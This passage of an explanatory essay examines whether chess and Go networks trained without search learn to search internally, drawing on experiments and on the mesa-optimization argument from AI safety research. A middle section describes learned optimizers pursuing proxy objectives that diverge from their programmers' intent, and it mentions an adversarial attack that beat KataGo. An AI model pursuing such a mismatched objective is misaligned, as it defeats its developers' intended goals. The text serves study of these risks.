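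Neither program builds a game tree, but both follow a procedure their designers chose as a substitute. They are therefore less informative than Chessformer about what a network learns when it isn't designed to look ahead. Chessformer's policy produces outputs only for the current position, so any representation of later moves would have to develop during training.

### Training with no search at all

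Chessformer and the ChessBench networks play without search but still depend on it, because a search produced their training targets. The network that Miłosz and colleagues trained further does too. DeepNash had reached expert level in Stratego without using search in either training or play. But in games where both players see everything, agents that never used search had usually been weak, like the PPO networks that Li and colleagues trained.

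Ota, Osa and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, obtained much better results with an algorithm called KLENT. It builds on Grill and colleagues' account of AlphaZero's training targets as a compromise between high estimates Q(a) and the current policy. KLENT keeps the compromise and drops the search. The network itself outputs Q(a) for all moves at once, and the target probability of each move is proportional to

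exp( (Q(a) + β log P(a)) / (α + β) )

where P(a) is the current probability. The constant β, set to 0.1, keeps changes gradual, and α, set to 0.03, keeps some probability on alternatives. If two moves are equally likely and the network rates one 0.1 higher than the other, the new target is 68% to 32%. The network learns Q from a mixture of the final result and its own estimates later in the same game.

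Ota and colleagues compared KLENT with AlphaZero and a later variant, Gumbel AlphaZero, in small versions of shogi and chess, nine-by-nine Go, Hex and Othello. Neither the agents nor their fixed opponents searched during the test games. The researchers counted the simulator calls each agent used in training, where each call generates one position in an actual game or a search. KLENT needed 75 million calls to win half the test games on average, and Gumbel AlphaZero needed 300 million.

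In nine-by-nine Go, they also varied the size of AlphaZero's searches and trained it for longer:

| Training method | Win rate after 800 million calls | Win rate after 4 billion calls |
|---|---|---|
| KLENT, no search | 89% | – |
| AlphaZero, 8 simulations per move | 69% | 85% |
| AlphaZero, 16 simulations per move | 57% | 89% |
| AlphaZero, 32 simulations per move | 34% | 83% |

AlphaZero caught up, but needed four to five times as many calls. KLENT saved less in time, overtaking the fixed opponent in nine-by-nine Go in a little over 25% less time than the AlphaZero methods. Ota and colleagues link KLENT's advantage to the branching factor, because the advantage was large in Go and Hex and small in the reduced versions of chess and shogi. But KLENT also did clearly better in Othello, which averaged only eight legal moves in their data, so the branching factor cannot be the whole explanation.

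KLENT's success also depends on the details of its algorithm. Two other recent methods without search, Munchausen DQN and GRPO, never won more than 8% of their games in nine-by-nine Go. Removing either of KLENT's two constraints on the policy made KLENT weaker.

On the full Go board, KLENT learned about as efficiently as AlphaZero with the same budget. When both networks played with 800 simulations per move, KLENT's network won every game against AlphaZero's. In nine-by-nine Go, KLENT's strength increased with the number of simulations, and with 2,000 per move it won 81% of its games against Pachi. A network trained without search can therefore still benefit from search during play. These experiments compare methods on small budgets. Ota and colleagues do not claim that KLENT would reach AlphaZero's final strength, and they say that search may still be better with thousands of GPUs.

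Liu and Wang (2026), in *Mastering the Game of Go with Self-play Experience Replay*, trained a search-free agent on the full board for much longer. Their program, QZero, uses Q-learning, a method that learns the value of each move and derives its policy from those values. Apart from a term that encourages varied play, the target for a move that does not end the game is

Q(s, a) = − Σ π(a′) Q(s′, a′)

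where s′ is the position after the move and π(a′) is the probability of each reply. The formula resembles the minimax rule, with the average reply in place of the best one. Instead of passing results back through a tree, QZero passes them back through its training, as each update makes the value of a position more consistent with the values one move later.

At first this process is unreliable because the later values are random too. In three attempts the network began to output the same value for every input and never recovered. Liu and Wang solved the problem by first training the network on final game results, after which all three attempts succeeded.

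QZero trained for five months on a single machine with seven GPUs. On an online Go platform its rank settled at 5 dan, a strong amateur level that Liu and Wang estimate at 2,000 to 2,100 Elo. When they call this comparable to AlphaGo, they mean AlphaGo's network without search, which is rated about 2,200. QZero is roughly 1,000 points below AlphaGo Zero's raw network, which trained on the results of searches. AlphaGo Zero also had far more hardware, and QZero was still improving steadily when training stopped, so this gap does not isolate the effect of using search in training.

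### Whether learned heuristics scale

One argument that a searchless network would have to search internally to match the best programs is that learned heuristics, or rules of thumb about which moves and positions are good, do not scale. According to this argument, if a network could learn only heuristics, making it larger or training it longer would eventually add little.

The ChessBench networks do not show such a limit. In the tournament, going from 9 to 136 million parameters added 234 points, or about 60 per doubling. The last doubling, to 270 million, added 40, which could be a slowdown but is also within the margin of error. Against bots on Lichess, the earlier doublings added 26 points each and the last added about 145. Monroe and Chalmers' networks with 6 and 243 million parameters differ by 242 points when they choose moves by policy, or about 45 per doubling, although the larger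 one also had more training data.

More data also helped. When Ruoss and colleagues trained on 10,000 games, networks with 7 million parameters or more began to memorize their training data. This problem disappeared with 100,000 games, and puzzle accuracy was higher still with a million.

Making the network deeper had a more limited effect. Among networks with about 9 million parameters, those with 8, 16 and 32 layers solved 79.5%, 81.3% and 79.5% of the puzzles. A network that searched internally would presumably need many layers to work through successive moves, but the deeper networks were also narrower, to keep the total size fixed, and that may have cancelled any benefit from the extra layers.

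Enlarging a network may improve its play too slowly to be practical. If each doubling in size kept adding 40 to 60 points and there were enough data, the largest ChessBench network would still have to be roughly 100 to 1,200 times larger to close the 412-point gap to its teacher. Better design has added strength with far less computation, as Chessformer's 56-fold saving shows. Better networks also strengthen the programs that search with them, so searchless players have to match stronger programs as they improve.

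The results therefore contradict the claim that learned heuristics stop improving at a modest level, but they are compatible with the weaker claim that heuristics improve too slowly to catch up with search. They also leave open whether these networks have learned only heuristics, because the rating of a network that had begun to search internally would also rise with size.

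## The argument that a strong policy would have to learn to search

The idea that a player without built-in search would have to search internally to match the best programs comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, an AI safety paper by Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). They concluded that for an ordinary reinforcement learning agent to play chess well, "it plausibly would have to learn to internally perform something like a tree search". They ran no experiments, because they expected learned search mainly in systems more advanced than those of 2019 and because it would have been hard to recognize inside a network.

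Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimizer, because the person who designed it did the searching. Training a neural network is optimization, since the training algorithm searches for weights that perform well. If the resulting network also searches, it is a second optimizer, which they named a mesa-optimizer. AlphaZero as a whole searches because programmers gave it a tree search. Its network would be a mesa-optimizer only if training had produced another search inside it.

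The agent in their example is a DQN, short for deep Q-network, a type of model-free agent that DeepMind developed for Atari games. The network takes a position s and outputs a value Q(s, a) for each move a, which estimates the result if the agent plays that move and continues as well as it can. The agent then plays the move with the highest value. In a game like chess, training moves each value toward

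Q(s, a) = − max Q(s′, a′)

where s′ is the position after the move and the maximum is over the opponent's replies. If the move ends the game, the target is the actual result. This rule looks one move ahead, but only in training. During play, the agent runs the network once and generates no later positions. QZero learned Go with nearly the same rule, using the average reply instead of the best one.

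A DQN could still search if its network learned to represent future positions and compare them. Hubinger and colleagues give TreeQN, a Q-learning agent designed to calculate Q using a tree search, as a model of what this might look like. A DQN with a flexible enough network might learn something similar by itself.

The claim assumes that the agent has reasonable limits on its computation. This assumption addresses a comment on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument that the same researchers posted online. The commenter pointed out that a DQN with unlimited time and memory could become a lookup table with the best move for every position. Such a table, which is Shannon's dictionary, would play perfectly without searching.

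### Optimization in training and in play

The argument starts from the premise that any given level of performance requires a minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, one for each time the optimizer halves the set of candidates, so narrowing 1,024 policies down to one takes ten bits. To guarantee a given standard of play, the optimizer has to eliminate every policy that falls short of it, which takes some minimum number of bits.

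Gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, adjusts the weights in small steps and does not visibly halve anything. Another commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* therefore suggested measuring the fraction of all possible weight settings that would do at least as well as the trained network. If the fraction were one in a million, training would have supplied about 20 bits. The premise is almost true by definition. But bits measure how selective the outcome is, not how much computation it took, so the premise leaves open whether training or search can supply them with less computation.

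The training algorithm can optimize by selecting a network with finely tuned heuristics, or the network can optimize as it runs by selecting among moves. Hubinger and colleagues think the first approach suits most machine learning models, because developers use far more computation to train a model than to run it once. But they say this approach "does not scale" for Go, chess and shogi, and that the best available programs for these games combine learned heuristics with MCTS.

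Search helped those programs, but the claim about scaling was too strong. Searchless chess networks have kept improving with size, though slowly, and in Jones's experiments with Hex on a small board, enough training replaced search completely. It may still be true that in large games, heuristics need so much more training to reach a given strength that search is the only practical way to get there.

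Hubinger and colleagues attribute the advantage of search to how diverse and branching these games are. They point out, as Jones later did, that a search only has to handle one position, while training has to prepare the network for every position. They add that a search can adapt immediately to a new position, whereas training can only change the network afterwards.

### A toy model of the trade-off

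Hubinger and colleagues put the point about diversity into a simple formula. Suppose an environment consists of N different situations, each of which requires a completely different policy. Training supplies P bits of optimization in total. It can spend some of them on building a search into the network, at a cost of f(x) for a search that supplies x bits whenever the network runs. It spends the rest on tuning heuristics, spread evenly over the N situations. The total optimization in each situation is then

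(P − f(x)) / N + x

The search counts in full toward the total because the network can use all of it in any situation. Hubinger and colleagues assume that training finds the value of x that maximizes this total.

The argument includes no worked example, but one is easy to construct. Let P be 10,000 and let f(x) be x², so that each additional unit of search uses more of the training budget than the last. Setting the derivative of the total, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2. The search cannot use more than the whole training budget, so x cannot exceed 100.

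| Situations (N) | Best x | Training spent on search | Tuning per situation | Total with search | Total without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 100 | 495 | 505 | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 2,500 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 200 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 50 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 10,000 | 0 | 100 | 10 |

With 20 situations, search raises the total by only 1%. With 200, it doubles the total and takes up the entire budget. Beyond that, the total with search stays at 100, while the total without search shrinks toward zero. The model therefore predicts that training will increasingly favour learned search as the environment becomes more diverse.

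Hubinger and colleagues warn that the model makes many questionable assumptions. They also note that N is vague, because an environment can have constant high-level features but random details, so the number of situations depends on the level at which one counts them.

### How well the model fits chess

In chess, tuning a policy for one position also helps in others, because a heuristic such as "do not leave the queen where a pawn can take it" applies in many positions. The assumption that every situation needs its own policy is therefore false for chess. The largest ChessBench network solved most of its test puzzles despite having seen almost none of the positions in training, which it could not have done if each position needed its own policy.

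Shared structure reduces the effective N. If 100 situations fall into 20 groups and one policy works for every situation in a group, search raises the total from 500 to 505 instead of from 100 to 125. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* made a similar point about GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. It did well on many tasks with the same policy of predicting the next word, so adding tasks did not spread its training as thinly as the formula implies.

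However, some positions share less structure than others. The Chessformer network almost never missed a mate in one but often missed a mate in five. Long tactics depend on the exact placement of several pieces, so a heuristic that works in one position may fail in another that looks almost the same. The effective N may be very large for such positions, and the model's prediction applies to them better than to chess as a whole.

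The amount of optimization needed to build a search, f(x), may also be much larger than in the example. If it were 100x², the best x for 100 situations would be half a bit, and search would raise the total only from 100 to 100.25. Hubinger and colleagues themselves give a reason to expect a large f(x). Gradient descent improves a network through many small changes, so it can reach an algorithm only if there is a path on which nearly every change helps. A tree search has to generate moves, evaluate the resulting positions and compare the evaluations, and much of this may have to be in place before any of it improves play.

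One way to represent this obstacle is to suppose that any search takes a fixed 3,000 bits to build, in addition to x². With 100 situations, the best search then gives a total of 95, which is worse than the 100 available without search. With 200 situations, the best search gives about 84, compared with 50 without it. The fixed requirement can therefore keep training from finding a search in a moderately diverse environment, even though search would still be worthwhile in a more diverse one.

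The formula also treats f as independent of the environment, on the grounds that optimization is a general procedure that looks the same everywhere. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* called this plainly false, because good search algorithms exploit the structure of their problem. For example, deciding whether a logical formula can be made true is hard in general but easy if each of its clauses has at most two terms. One of the researchers replied that f would vary somewhat, but that environments probably differ more in how much optimization they require than in how hard a search is to build, though the commenter had the opposite intuition.

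Experiments with game programs support the commenter on this point. A chess search needs an evaluator, which consists of heuristics that have to work across all kinds of positions. When Li and colleagues added search to a chess network that gave nearly the same value to all quiet positions, the search contributed nothing. So the contributions of search and tuning are not independent and cannot simply be added. However, the ratings of KataGo and Leela suggest that, past some minimum, better heuristics do not make search much less useful. An agent with good heuristics would therefore gain much from learning to search, although, unlike the model at N = 200, it could not replace its heuristics with search.

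### From the best method to the only one

The argument is weakest where it moves from the success of MCTS to the conclusion about DQN. Hubinger and colleagues write that such games are "arguably" only adequately solvable with search, but their evidence is that engineers chose to use it. Engineers had good reasons to use search even if it wasn't necessary, because they already had the exact rules and a tree search is a short program that can call the same network thousands of times. A network that learned to search would have to represent the rules in its weights and fit the whole search into one pass. Search may therefore be a poor use of computation inside the network, even if it is the best use outside it.

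The argument also depends on what "play well" means. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization* expected that a very large collection of heuristics, trained with all the computing resources in the world, could play chess well, and added that AlphaZero's network without MCTS might already do so. One of the researchers who wrote the piece estimated that this network played at International Master level, one rank below grandmaster. The researcher suspected that the network did some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program, but agreed that the answer depended on how strong a player must be to play "well" and how much internal computation counts as a tree search.

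The claim is hard to confirm or refute without those two thresholds. If researchers found a strong network that did not search, defenders of the claim could say it was not strong enough. If the network looked a few moves ahead, critics could say that this was not tree search. The ChessBench and Chessformer networks already play better than most humans, so researchers can test the claim at a low strength threshold by looking inside them. They cannot do this at the level of Stockfish with a full search, because no searchless network plays that well.

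The commenter went further, arguing that heuristics alone are enough for any level of performance and that making a network larger could even lead it to stop searching. Another reader replied with a game in which this seems impossible. Players take turns adding an A or a B to a string of characters. After each turn, the program replaces the string with its SHA-256 hash, a standard function whose output looks random. After ten turns, the first player wins if the first bit of the result is 1.

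This game has only 1,024 lines of play, so a computer can search all of them almost instantly. But changing one letter changes the hash unpredictably, and a position has no visible features that show who is winning. A network could memorize the best moves if the game always started from the same string, but not if it started from a random one, and then there seems to be no alternative to calculating the hashes. The commenter accepted the example and restricted the claim to "realistic" tasks, but could not define them.

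Tic-tac-toe is at the other extreme, since a few simple rules are enough for perfect play. Chess lies between the two. Features such as material and king safety predict the result well, but in tactical positions, moving a pawn one square can reverse it. The hash game therefore shows that some tasks require search, and makes it less likely that any general argument about tasks can settle whether a strong chess policy must search.

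### The compression argument

Hubinger and colleagues' second argument concerns the length of a policy's description and does not depend on the toy model. Playing well in a complicated environment takes a complicated policy. Training tends to favour simple solutions, and one way to simplify a complicated policy is to store a method for finding good moves instead of the moves themselves.

Their example is a long maze. A list of every turn on the way to the exit might need thousands of entries, while a program that can find a path through any maze takes only a few lines. A training process strongly biased toward short programs might therefore produce a general maze solver, even from a single maze. They expect the effect to be strongest in tasks with varied details and common high-level features. They give Go, chess and shogi as examples, because a tree search guided by heuristics works in every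 position of these games.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* (2022), an online essay, objects that the argument ignores how much computation the program needs. Program length is a natural measure of simplicity for human programmers, who want code that is easy to write and check. By that measure, the ideal chess player is the full minimax search, which needs little more than the rules and a short loop. But by Shannon's estimate, that search would take 10⁹⁰ years or more to choose a move.

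Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the weights of a network whose size is fixed in advance, so the number of steps in each pass is fixed too. The essay gives the example of a network with 50 consecutive steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training optimizes the weights for the best approximate answer within those limits, and a shorter description does not free up any computation or memory. Any computation the network uses to examine bad moves is unavailable for better heuristics.

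Hubinger and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They expected a penalty on description length to favour learned search and a penalty on running time to work against it, and they conjectured that the smallest circuit able to solve a problem could never be a mesa-optimizer. They also expected search to be more likely in recurrent networks, which can continue a calculation from one step to the next. The dispute is about which pressure is stronger in practice. For an ordinary chess network with a fixed number of layers, the limit on running time is strict, while the preference for short descriptions is indirect and hard to measure.

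One commenter on the essay defended a version of the compression argument, saying that more of the possible weight settings produce simple behaviour than complicated behaviour, so training is more likely to find simple behaviour. The essay's author replied that gradient descent tends to find functions that are small in a mathematical sense, which is different from having a short description. Neither offered evidence from game-playing networks.

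The essay also describes cases in which its objection fails. An agent trained in random mazes may find no pattern that beats searching, so it would lose little by searching, and even a weak preference for simplicity could then be enough to favor search. Evolution is another exception, because it had to specify the brain through a limited amount of DNA. Hubinger and colleagues use humans as an example of optimizers produced by another optimizer, but gradient descent has no such bottleneck, since it sets each weight of a network directly.

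### Search, heuristics and mixtures of the two

Part of the disagreement is over the word "search". *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* uses it to mean a process that evaluates multiple candidates and returns the best. Its standard counterexample is a thermostat, which compares the temperature with a target and responds without considering alternatives. The researcher John Wentworth replied that search means any general method that takes a problem from a broad class and returns a solution. Wentworth thinks people solving hard problems spend most of their effort on subproblems and analogies and list few complete solutions.

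Under Wentworth's definition, a network could search without containing anything like MCTS. But the definition also requires a method that works on many kinds of problem, which is more than chess requires. A network that compared three candidate moves by looking two moves ahead would be searching in the essay's sense but not in Wentworth's. The essay's sense is more useful for comparing networks with game programs, because those programs generate and compare candidate moves.

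*Clarifying mesa optimization*, an essay from a training programme for alignment researchers, predicts that networks will combine heuristics with fragments of search, such as checking one forcing reply in a familiar kind of position. It compares a network to a chess grandmaster who has one second to move. The grandmaster has no time for a systematic search and relies on heuristics, many of which came from years of calculating with more time.

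The essay's main reason is that an ordinary network cannot run the same layer in a loop. To repeat a step of MCTS, it would have to learn a separate copy of that step in each of several layers. With so few steps available, its layers are probably better used for heuristics that handle several moves at once. If this is right, training would not have to assemble a complete search before gaining anything, because each fragment could help by itself. The initial barrier in the toy model would be low, but the result would not look much like a tree search.

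The essay makes three testable predictions. The first is that networks trained to solve mazes or play chess will not apply one procedure repeatedly, as a programmer's solution would. The second is that a language model will use different internal circuits for chess and Go, even though MCTS works for both. The third is that search-like computation will increase gradually as models grow, with no clear point at which a network starts to search.

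Evan Hubinger made a similar guess about existing agents in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. Hubinger suggested that OpenAI Five, which mastered Dota 2 without a tree search, was probably a "grab bag of heuristics" with little internal search. Hubinger also guessed that most systems at the time were not mesa-optimizers, but stressed that nobody could look inside them well enough to know. The 2019 argument was about games like chess, whose branching structure seemed to make heuristics unusually inefficient, and not about complex behaviour in general.

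### A learned search and its objective

Hubinger and colleagues cared about the difference between search and heuristics because a search needs a criterion for choosing among its candidates, which they call the mesa-objective. Programmers specify the training objective, such as winning the game, but training selects a network for its behaviour, not directly for its mesa-objective.

Suppose an agent learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes, and every door in training is red. An agent that looks for doors and one that looks for red things would behave identically, so training would not favour the first. In a new maze with blue doors and other red objects, the second agent could still plan well, but it would plan routes to the red objects instead of the doors its programmers intended. An agent with no internal search might just get lost.

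On AXRP, Hubinger explained that observing the agent in training cannot reveal which objective it has, because it behaves the same way in both cases. Only its internal structure or its behaviour in a new situation would show the difference. Hubinger and colleagues therefore define an optimizer by how it works internally rather than by what it appears to pursue.

Limited computation makes a mismatch more likely, because a substitute objective that is easier to calculate may serve almost as well in training. In chess, an internal search that fitted into one pass of a network could rarely reach checkmate, so it would need a nearer goal, such as winning material. Pursuing that goal would usually help the agent win. But an agent whose search aimed only at material would take a sacrificed queen and overlook the mate that followed. A good evaluator avoids this mistake by estimating the final result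 of the game.

However, a mismatch of this kind does not require internal search. *Malign generalization without internal search* describes a simulated spacecraft that learns to land on a pad that is always red in training. It could learn separate rules for firing its thrusters depending on where the red ground is, and switch between them without comparing plans. If the ground elsewhere were red, it would land competently in the wrong place. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for a coherent objective. Finding that a chess network does not search would therefore rule out only one source of the mismatch.

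### Building the search in by hand

In a program like AlphaZero, the rules, the search budget and the evaluator are separate parts. Programmers can read the code that selects moves, limit the number of simulations or replace the evaluator without changing the rest. In 2020, for example, Stockfish's developers replaced its hand-written evaluator with a neural network. In a learned search, all these parts would be spread over millions of weights, and nothing would mark which weights represent the objective.

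Even in explicit code, labels can be misleading. Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, described a maze program in which a variable called "my_utility" measures the length of a path and a function called "my_maximizer" finds the minimum. The program therefore finds the shortest path, although the names suggest it finds the longest. Hubinger agreed that the true objective is the opposite of the labelled one, and took the example as a warning for attempts to read objectives out of networks.

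Programmers cannot change a game program's objective as easily as its search budget. To make AlphaZero play for a draw, they would have to retrain the network as well as redefine the results of finished games, which would take one line of code. Without retraining, its evaluator would still estimate the chance of winning, and its policy would still direct the search toward winning moves.

Hubinger and colleagues suggest that building a search in by hand might also make a learned search less likely, because the network would have less to gain from searching itself. Hand-built search could let programmers train the objective directly, by teaching a model to predict the result and leaving the choice of actions to the search. Training would then penalize a wrong prediction even when it led to a good move.

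The toy model does not support the first suggestion as it stands. If a hand-built search adds h bits in every situation, the total becomes (P − f(x))/N + x + h, and the best x does not change. The suggestion holds only if optimization beyond a certain amount brings little benefit. Suppose the task needs 100 bits per situation and tuning alone supplies 50. The network then has to learn to search, unless a hand-built search supplies the other 50. Chess programs are far from the point where more optimization stops helping much, since even the best still gain strength from better networks.

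AlphaZero's training method is another reason for doubt. The policy learns to predict the share of visits each move receives in a search that has looked many moves ahead. Training therefore directly rewards any look-ahead inside the network that improves these predictions. For this reason, *Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* argues less confidently that AlphaZero's policy network probably doesn't search than it does for AlphaStar.

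Training the objective directly also has limits. Hubinger and colleagues note that a model of the objective can still be wrong in situations unlike those in training. KataGo's evaluator, for example, learned to predict the winner directly and still misjudged the ring attack.

*Gradient descent doesn't select for inner search* questions whether explicit search is safer. If the main danger is strong search for a simple but mistaken objective, a program with a hand-built search has that combination, while a trained network full of heuristics may not. The essay suggests that the network could even be more predictable, although its code is harder to read. This is speculative, and heuristics alone are not reliably predictable either, since KataGo's network without search lost every game to the adversary.

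The effect of hand-written search on a program's network may depend mostly on how much time the search leaves the network for each position. Stockfish's small, fast network can do almost no lookahead of its own, while Leela's does far more computation on each position. Both programs use hand-written search, but if either network has also learned to search, it is much more likely to be Leela's.

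## What would count as search inside a network, and whether it would fit

A good move is not enough evidence that a network like Leela's has learned to search, because the network could arrive at the same move in at least five ways.

One example is the smothered mate, a standard chess combination. Black's king stands in the corner, and its own pawns occupy two of the three squares around it. White moves the queen to the third square, where a knight protects it. The king cannot capture the queen, so a rook has to, and the rook now fills the king's last free square. White's knight then gives checkmate.

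Suppose a network picks the queen move. It may be recalling a stored answer for this exact position, as in Shannon's dictionary. It may be applying a pattern, such as "with the king in the corner and a knight nearby, a queen sacrifice often works". Many searches may have produced the training targets from which the network learned that pattern, but it can apply the pattern without representing the knight's later move. If the network does represent that move, and doing so makes the queen move more likely, it is using look-ahead. In plan refinement, the network holds one plan and revises it in steps, perhaps starting with a plan to win the rook and ending with the sacrifice. In internal search, it represents several continuations, estimates the value of each and picks the best.

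Look-ahead is a weaker condition than internal search because it requires considering only a single line of play. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) report look-ahead in a Leela network, but they did not test whether the network compares different lines, a process they think one might call search.

### Evidence from inside a network

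Researchers can examine a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. A probe is a small model trained to read specific information from these activations, such as White's move after next. Activation patching replaces some activations with those from a slightly different position and measures how much the network's choice of move changes. Ablation sets some activations to zero.

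A probe can succeed even if the network does not look ahead. The probe may be working out the future move itself from information about the present position, or the network may represent the move without using it. Training the same probe on a network with random weights helps to rule out the first possibility, while patching and ablation test whether the network uses the move.

| Process | Evidence for it | Not enough by itself |
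|---|---|---|
| Recall | Right answers on training positions, wrong ones on similar new positions | Good results on positions that may also be in the training data |
| Pattern | The same choice wherever the pattern appears, even where a small difference makes the move fail | A probe that finds no future move |
| Look-ahead | A probe can read a future move, and disrupting its representation changes the present choice | A successful probe |
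| Plan refinement | A readable plan that changes from step to step, with later versions depending on earlier ones | Move predictions that improve from layer to layer |
| Internal search | Several continuations with separate values, where lowering the value of the favourite switches the choice to another | An output that gives several moves a substantial probability |

Improvement from layer to layer is weak evidence of search because it also occurs without planning. Jenner and colleagues cite research suggesting that networks of this type add up the results of many shallow computations and so improve their predictions gradually. The predictions of a network that used only heuristics would therefore also change between layers.

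One network can combine several of these processes. In ChessBench, 14.7% of the ordinary test positions also occur in the training data, mostly from the first few moves of a game. Ruoss and colleagues left them in to keep the test realistic. Recall could explain the network's choices in those repeated positions, but not in the puzzles, which are nearly all new to it.

### Selection and control

All five definitions refer to what happens inside the network. Abram Demski discusses the alternative in *Selection vs Control*, an essay responding to Hubinger and colleagues' account of mesa-optimizers. A selection process can try many options and get feedback on each, and only its final output matters. Demski's example is simulated annealing, which proposes one solution after another and gradually finds better ones. A control process, such as the guidance system of a heat-seeking missile, follows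 only one path, and each step affects which options remain.

A chess program is a controller during a game, since every move counts and it cannot take any back. It chooses each move by selection, because it can examine thousands of continuations before committing to one. Demski describes selection in terms of its internal workings and control mainly in terms of its results. Strong play is therefore evidence of good control, whatever the network does inside. Internal search does not guarantee strong play, because search also needs a good evaluator.

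Recall and patterns provide control without selection. So does look-ahead along a single line, which resembles a missile that tracks its target with a simple model of the world but steers by a formula. Plan refinement may or may not involve selection. Demski counts local search, which considers only small changes to the current option, as selection. A network is therefore searching if it keeps a revision only when it rates the new plan above the old one, because it is comparing two continuations at a time. It is not searching if it just corrects its plan, as a thermostat corrects the temperature.

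The first of three hard cases for these definitions is a perfect lookup table. It would play exactly like a full minimax search, so nobody could tell the two apart from their games, however many they played. The table does not search, although somebody would have had to search to fill it in.

It is less clear whether a detector for mates in one would count as search. A network could detect checkmate by representing every reply and finding that none helps, which would be look-ahead. It could instead use patterns in the arrangement of the pieces to check that the king is under attack and has no safe square, and that nothing can capture or block the attacker. Chessformer's 99.9% accuracy on mates in one therefore does not show which method it uses.

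The last case is a network that scores all legal moves in parallel, like a DQN. Picking the highest-scoring move is selection among moves, but it involves no comparison of continuations if the scores come straight from patterns in the present position. The network is searching internally only if each score depends on a representation of what could follow the move, such as the opponent's best reply. Scoring all the moves at once does not rule out search, since a search can examine its candidates in parallel.

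### Steps in sequence and steps in parallel

The Leela network that Jenner and colleagues studied has 15 layers and 109 million parameters. Each layer processes all 64 squares at once but needs the output of the layer before it. An MCTS search with 400 simulations runs a network like this about 400 times, and the path of each simulation depends on the results of earlier ones. Running the simulations strictly in order would take about 6,000 layers in sequence, so a single pass through the network cannot reproduce such a search step by step.

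A network could in principle avoid much of this sequence by evaluating all positions at the same depth together, much as Frankston and Howard's program does. Looking three moves ahead would take three steps to generate the moves, some more to evaluate the final positions, and three to pass the values back. If each step of generating moves or passing back values took one layer, nine of the 15 layers would be left for evaluation.

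Space is a tighter limit. Between layers, this network stores 768 numbers for each square, or 49,152 in total. That allows about 40 numbers for each of the 1,225 lines two moves deep, but only about one for each of the roughly 43,000 lines three moves deep. An exhaustive search could hardly go beyond two moves, even if the network stored nothing else. A selective search could go further, since considering three candidates at every turn produces only 81 lines four moves deep.

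The evaluations would also have to be crude compared with those in Leela's ordinary search. If Chessformer divided its 7.6 billion operations among 400 positions, each would get 19 million, which is plenty for a formula like Shannon's but far less than Leela's search uses per position.

Many chess tactics may not need a long sequence of steps. When Ruoss and colleagues varied the depth of their small networks, one with only two layers solved 54.7% of the puzzles, and one with 16 layers solved 81.3%. The networks scored one given move at a time, so they did not have to generate the first move themselves. A four-layer network solved just 40.5%, so depth was not the only influence.

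### What complexity theory rules out

Complexity theory sets exact limits on what a network of fixed depth can compute, but only for problems whose size can grow without bound. To apply it to board games, theorists extend the games to n-by-n boards and study how the time needed to determine the winner from a given position increases with n.

*Playing Games with Algorithms*, a survey of such results, lists chess, shogi and Go under Japanese rules as EXPTIME-complete. EXPTIME is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve in at most 2^p(n) steps for some polynomial p, where n is the size of the input. "Complete" means that a polynomial-time algorithm can translate any problem in the class into a position of the game on a large enough board. Some problems in EXPTIME provably take more than polynomial time, so these games do too. This result does not depend on an unproved conjecture such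 as P ≠ NP.

*Fundamentals of Computing* (2020) illustrates the method of proof with Linear Chess, a toy game in which two armies fight along a line. It shows that a fast algorithm for Linear Chess would also solve an artificial game that provably takes exponential time.

The complexity depends on the exact rules. In the chess result, each side has one king, the numbers of other pieces grow with the board, and games can be exponentially long. With a counterpart of the fifty-move rule, which declares a draw after a long stretch without captures or pawn moves, generalized chess is only PSPACE-complete, according to *Go under Chinese Rules with a Succinct Game History* (Bläser and Czerner, 2026). PSPACE is the class of problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Most theorists believe that some of these take more than polynomial time, but nobody has proved it.

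The proof for Go covers only a well-defined set of positions under the Japanese rules because, as Couëtoux and colleagues note, those rules are not fully defined. Chinese rules forbid repeating any earlier position, so whether a move is legal depends on the whole game so far. Bläser and Czerner proved that Go under these rules is complete for EXPSPACE, the class of problems solvable with exponential memory, if the input includes a compact description of the earlier positions. Without that description, its exact complexity is still open.

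Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and about log n bits of precision for an input of length n can solve only problems in a much smaller class, TC⁰. This class contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve with threshold gates, which check whether at least, or at most, a certain number of their inputs are 1. The limit comes from the same parallelism that makes transformers fast to train. A fixed-depth circuit can do the work of one layer, and the number of layers does not increase with the input's length, so a fixed-depth circuit can also do the work of the whole transformer.

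Every problem in the version of TC⁰ that Merrill and Sabharwal use has a polynomial-time algorithm. Generalized chess, shogi and Go under Japanese rules have no such algorithm, so no fixed-depth transformer can identify the winner of every position on boards of every size. For chess with a draw rule, the same conclusion follows if PSPACE contains problems that take more than polynomial time. The proof assumes that one transformer handles every board size, so it does not apply to using a different network for each size.

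None of this shows that a good player has to search. A version of AlphaZero whose number of simulations grew polynomially with the size of the board would also fail, because it would still run in polynomial time. A TC⁰ circuit can also search to a fixed depth. The number of move sequences of a fixed length grows only polynomially with n, so a fixed-depth circuit can generate them all in parallel and then take the highest or lowest value at each level, as long as its evaluator is also in TC⁰.

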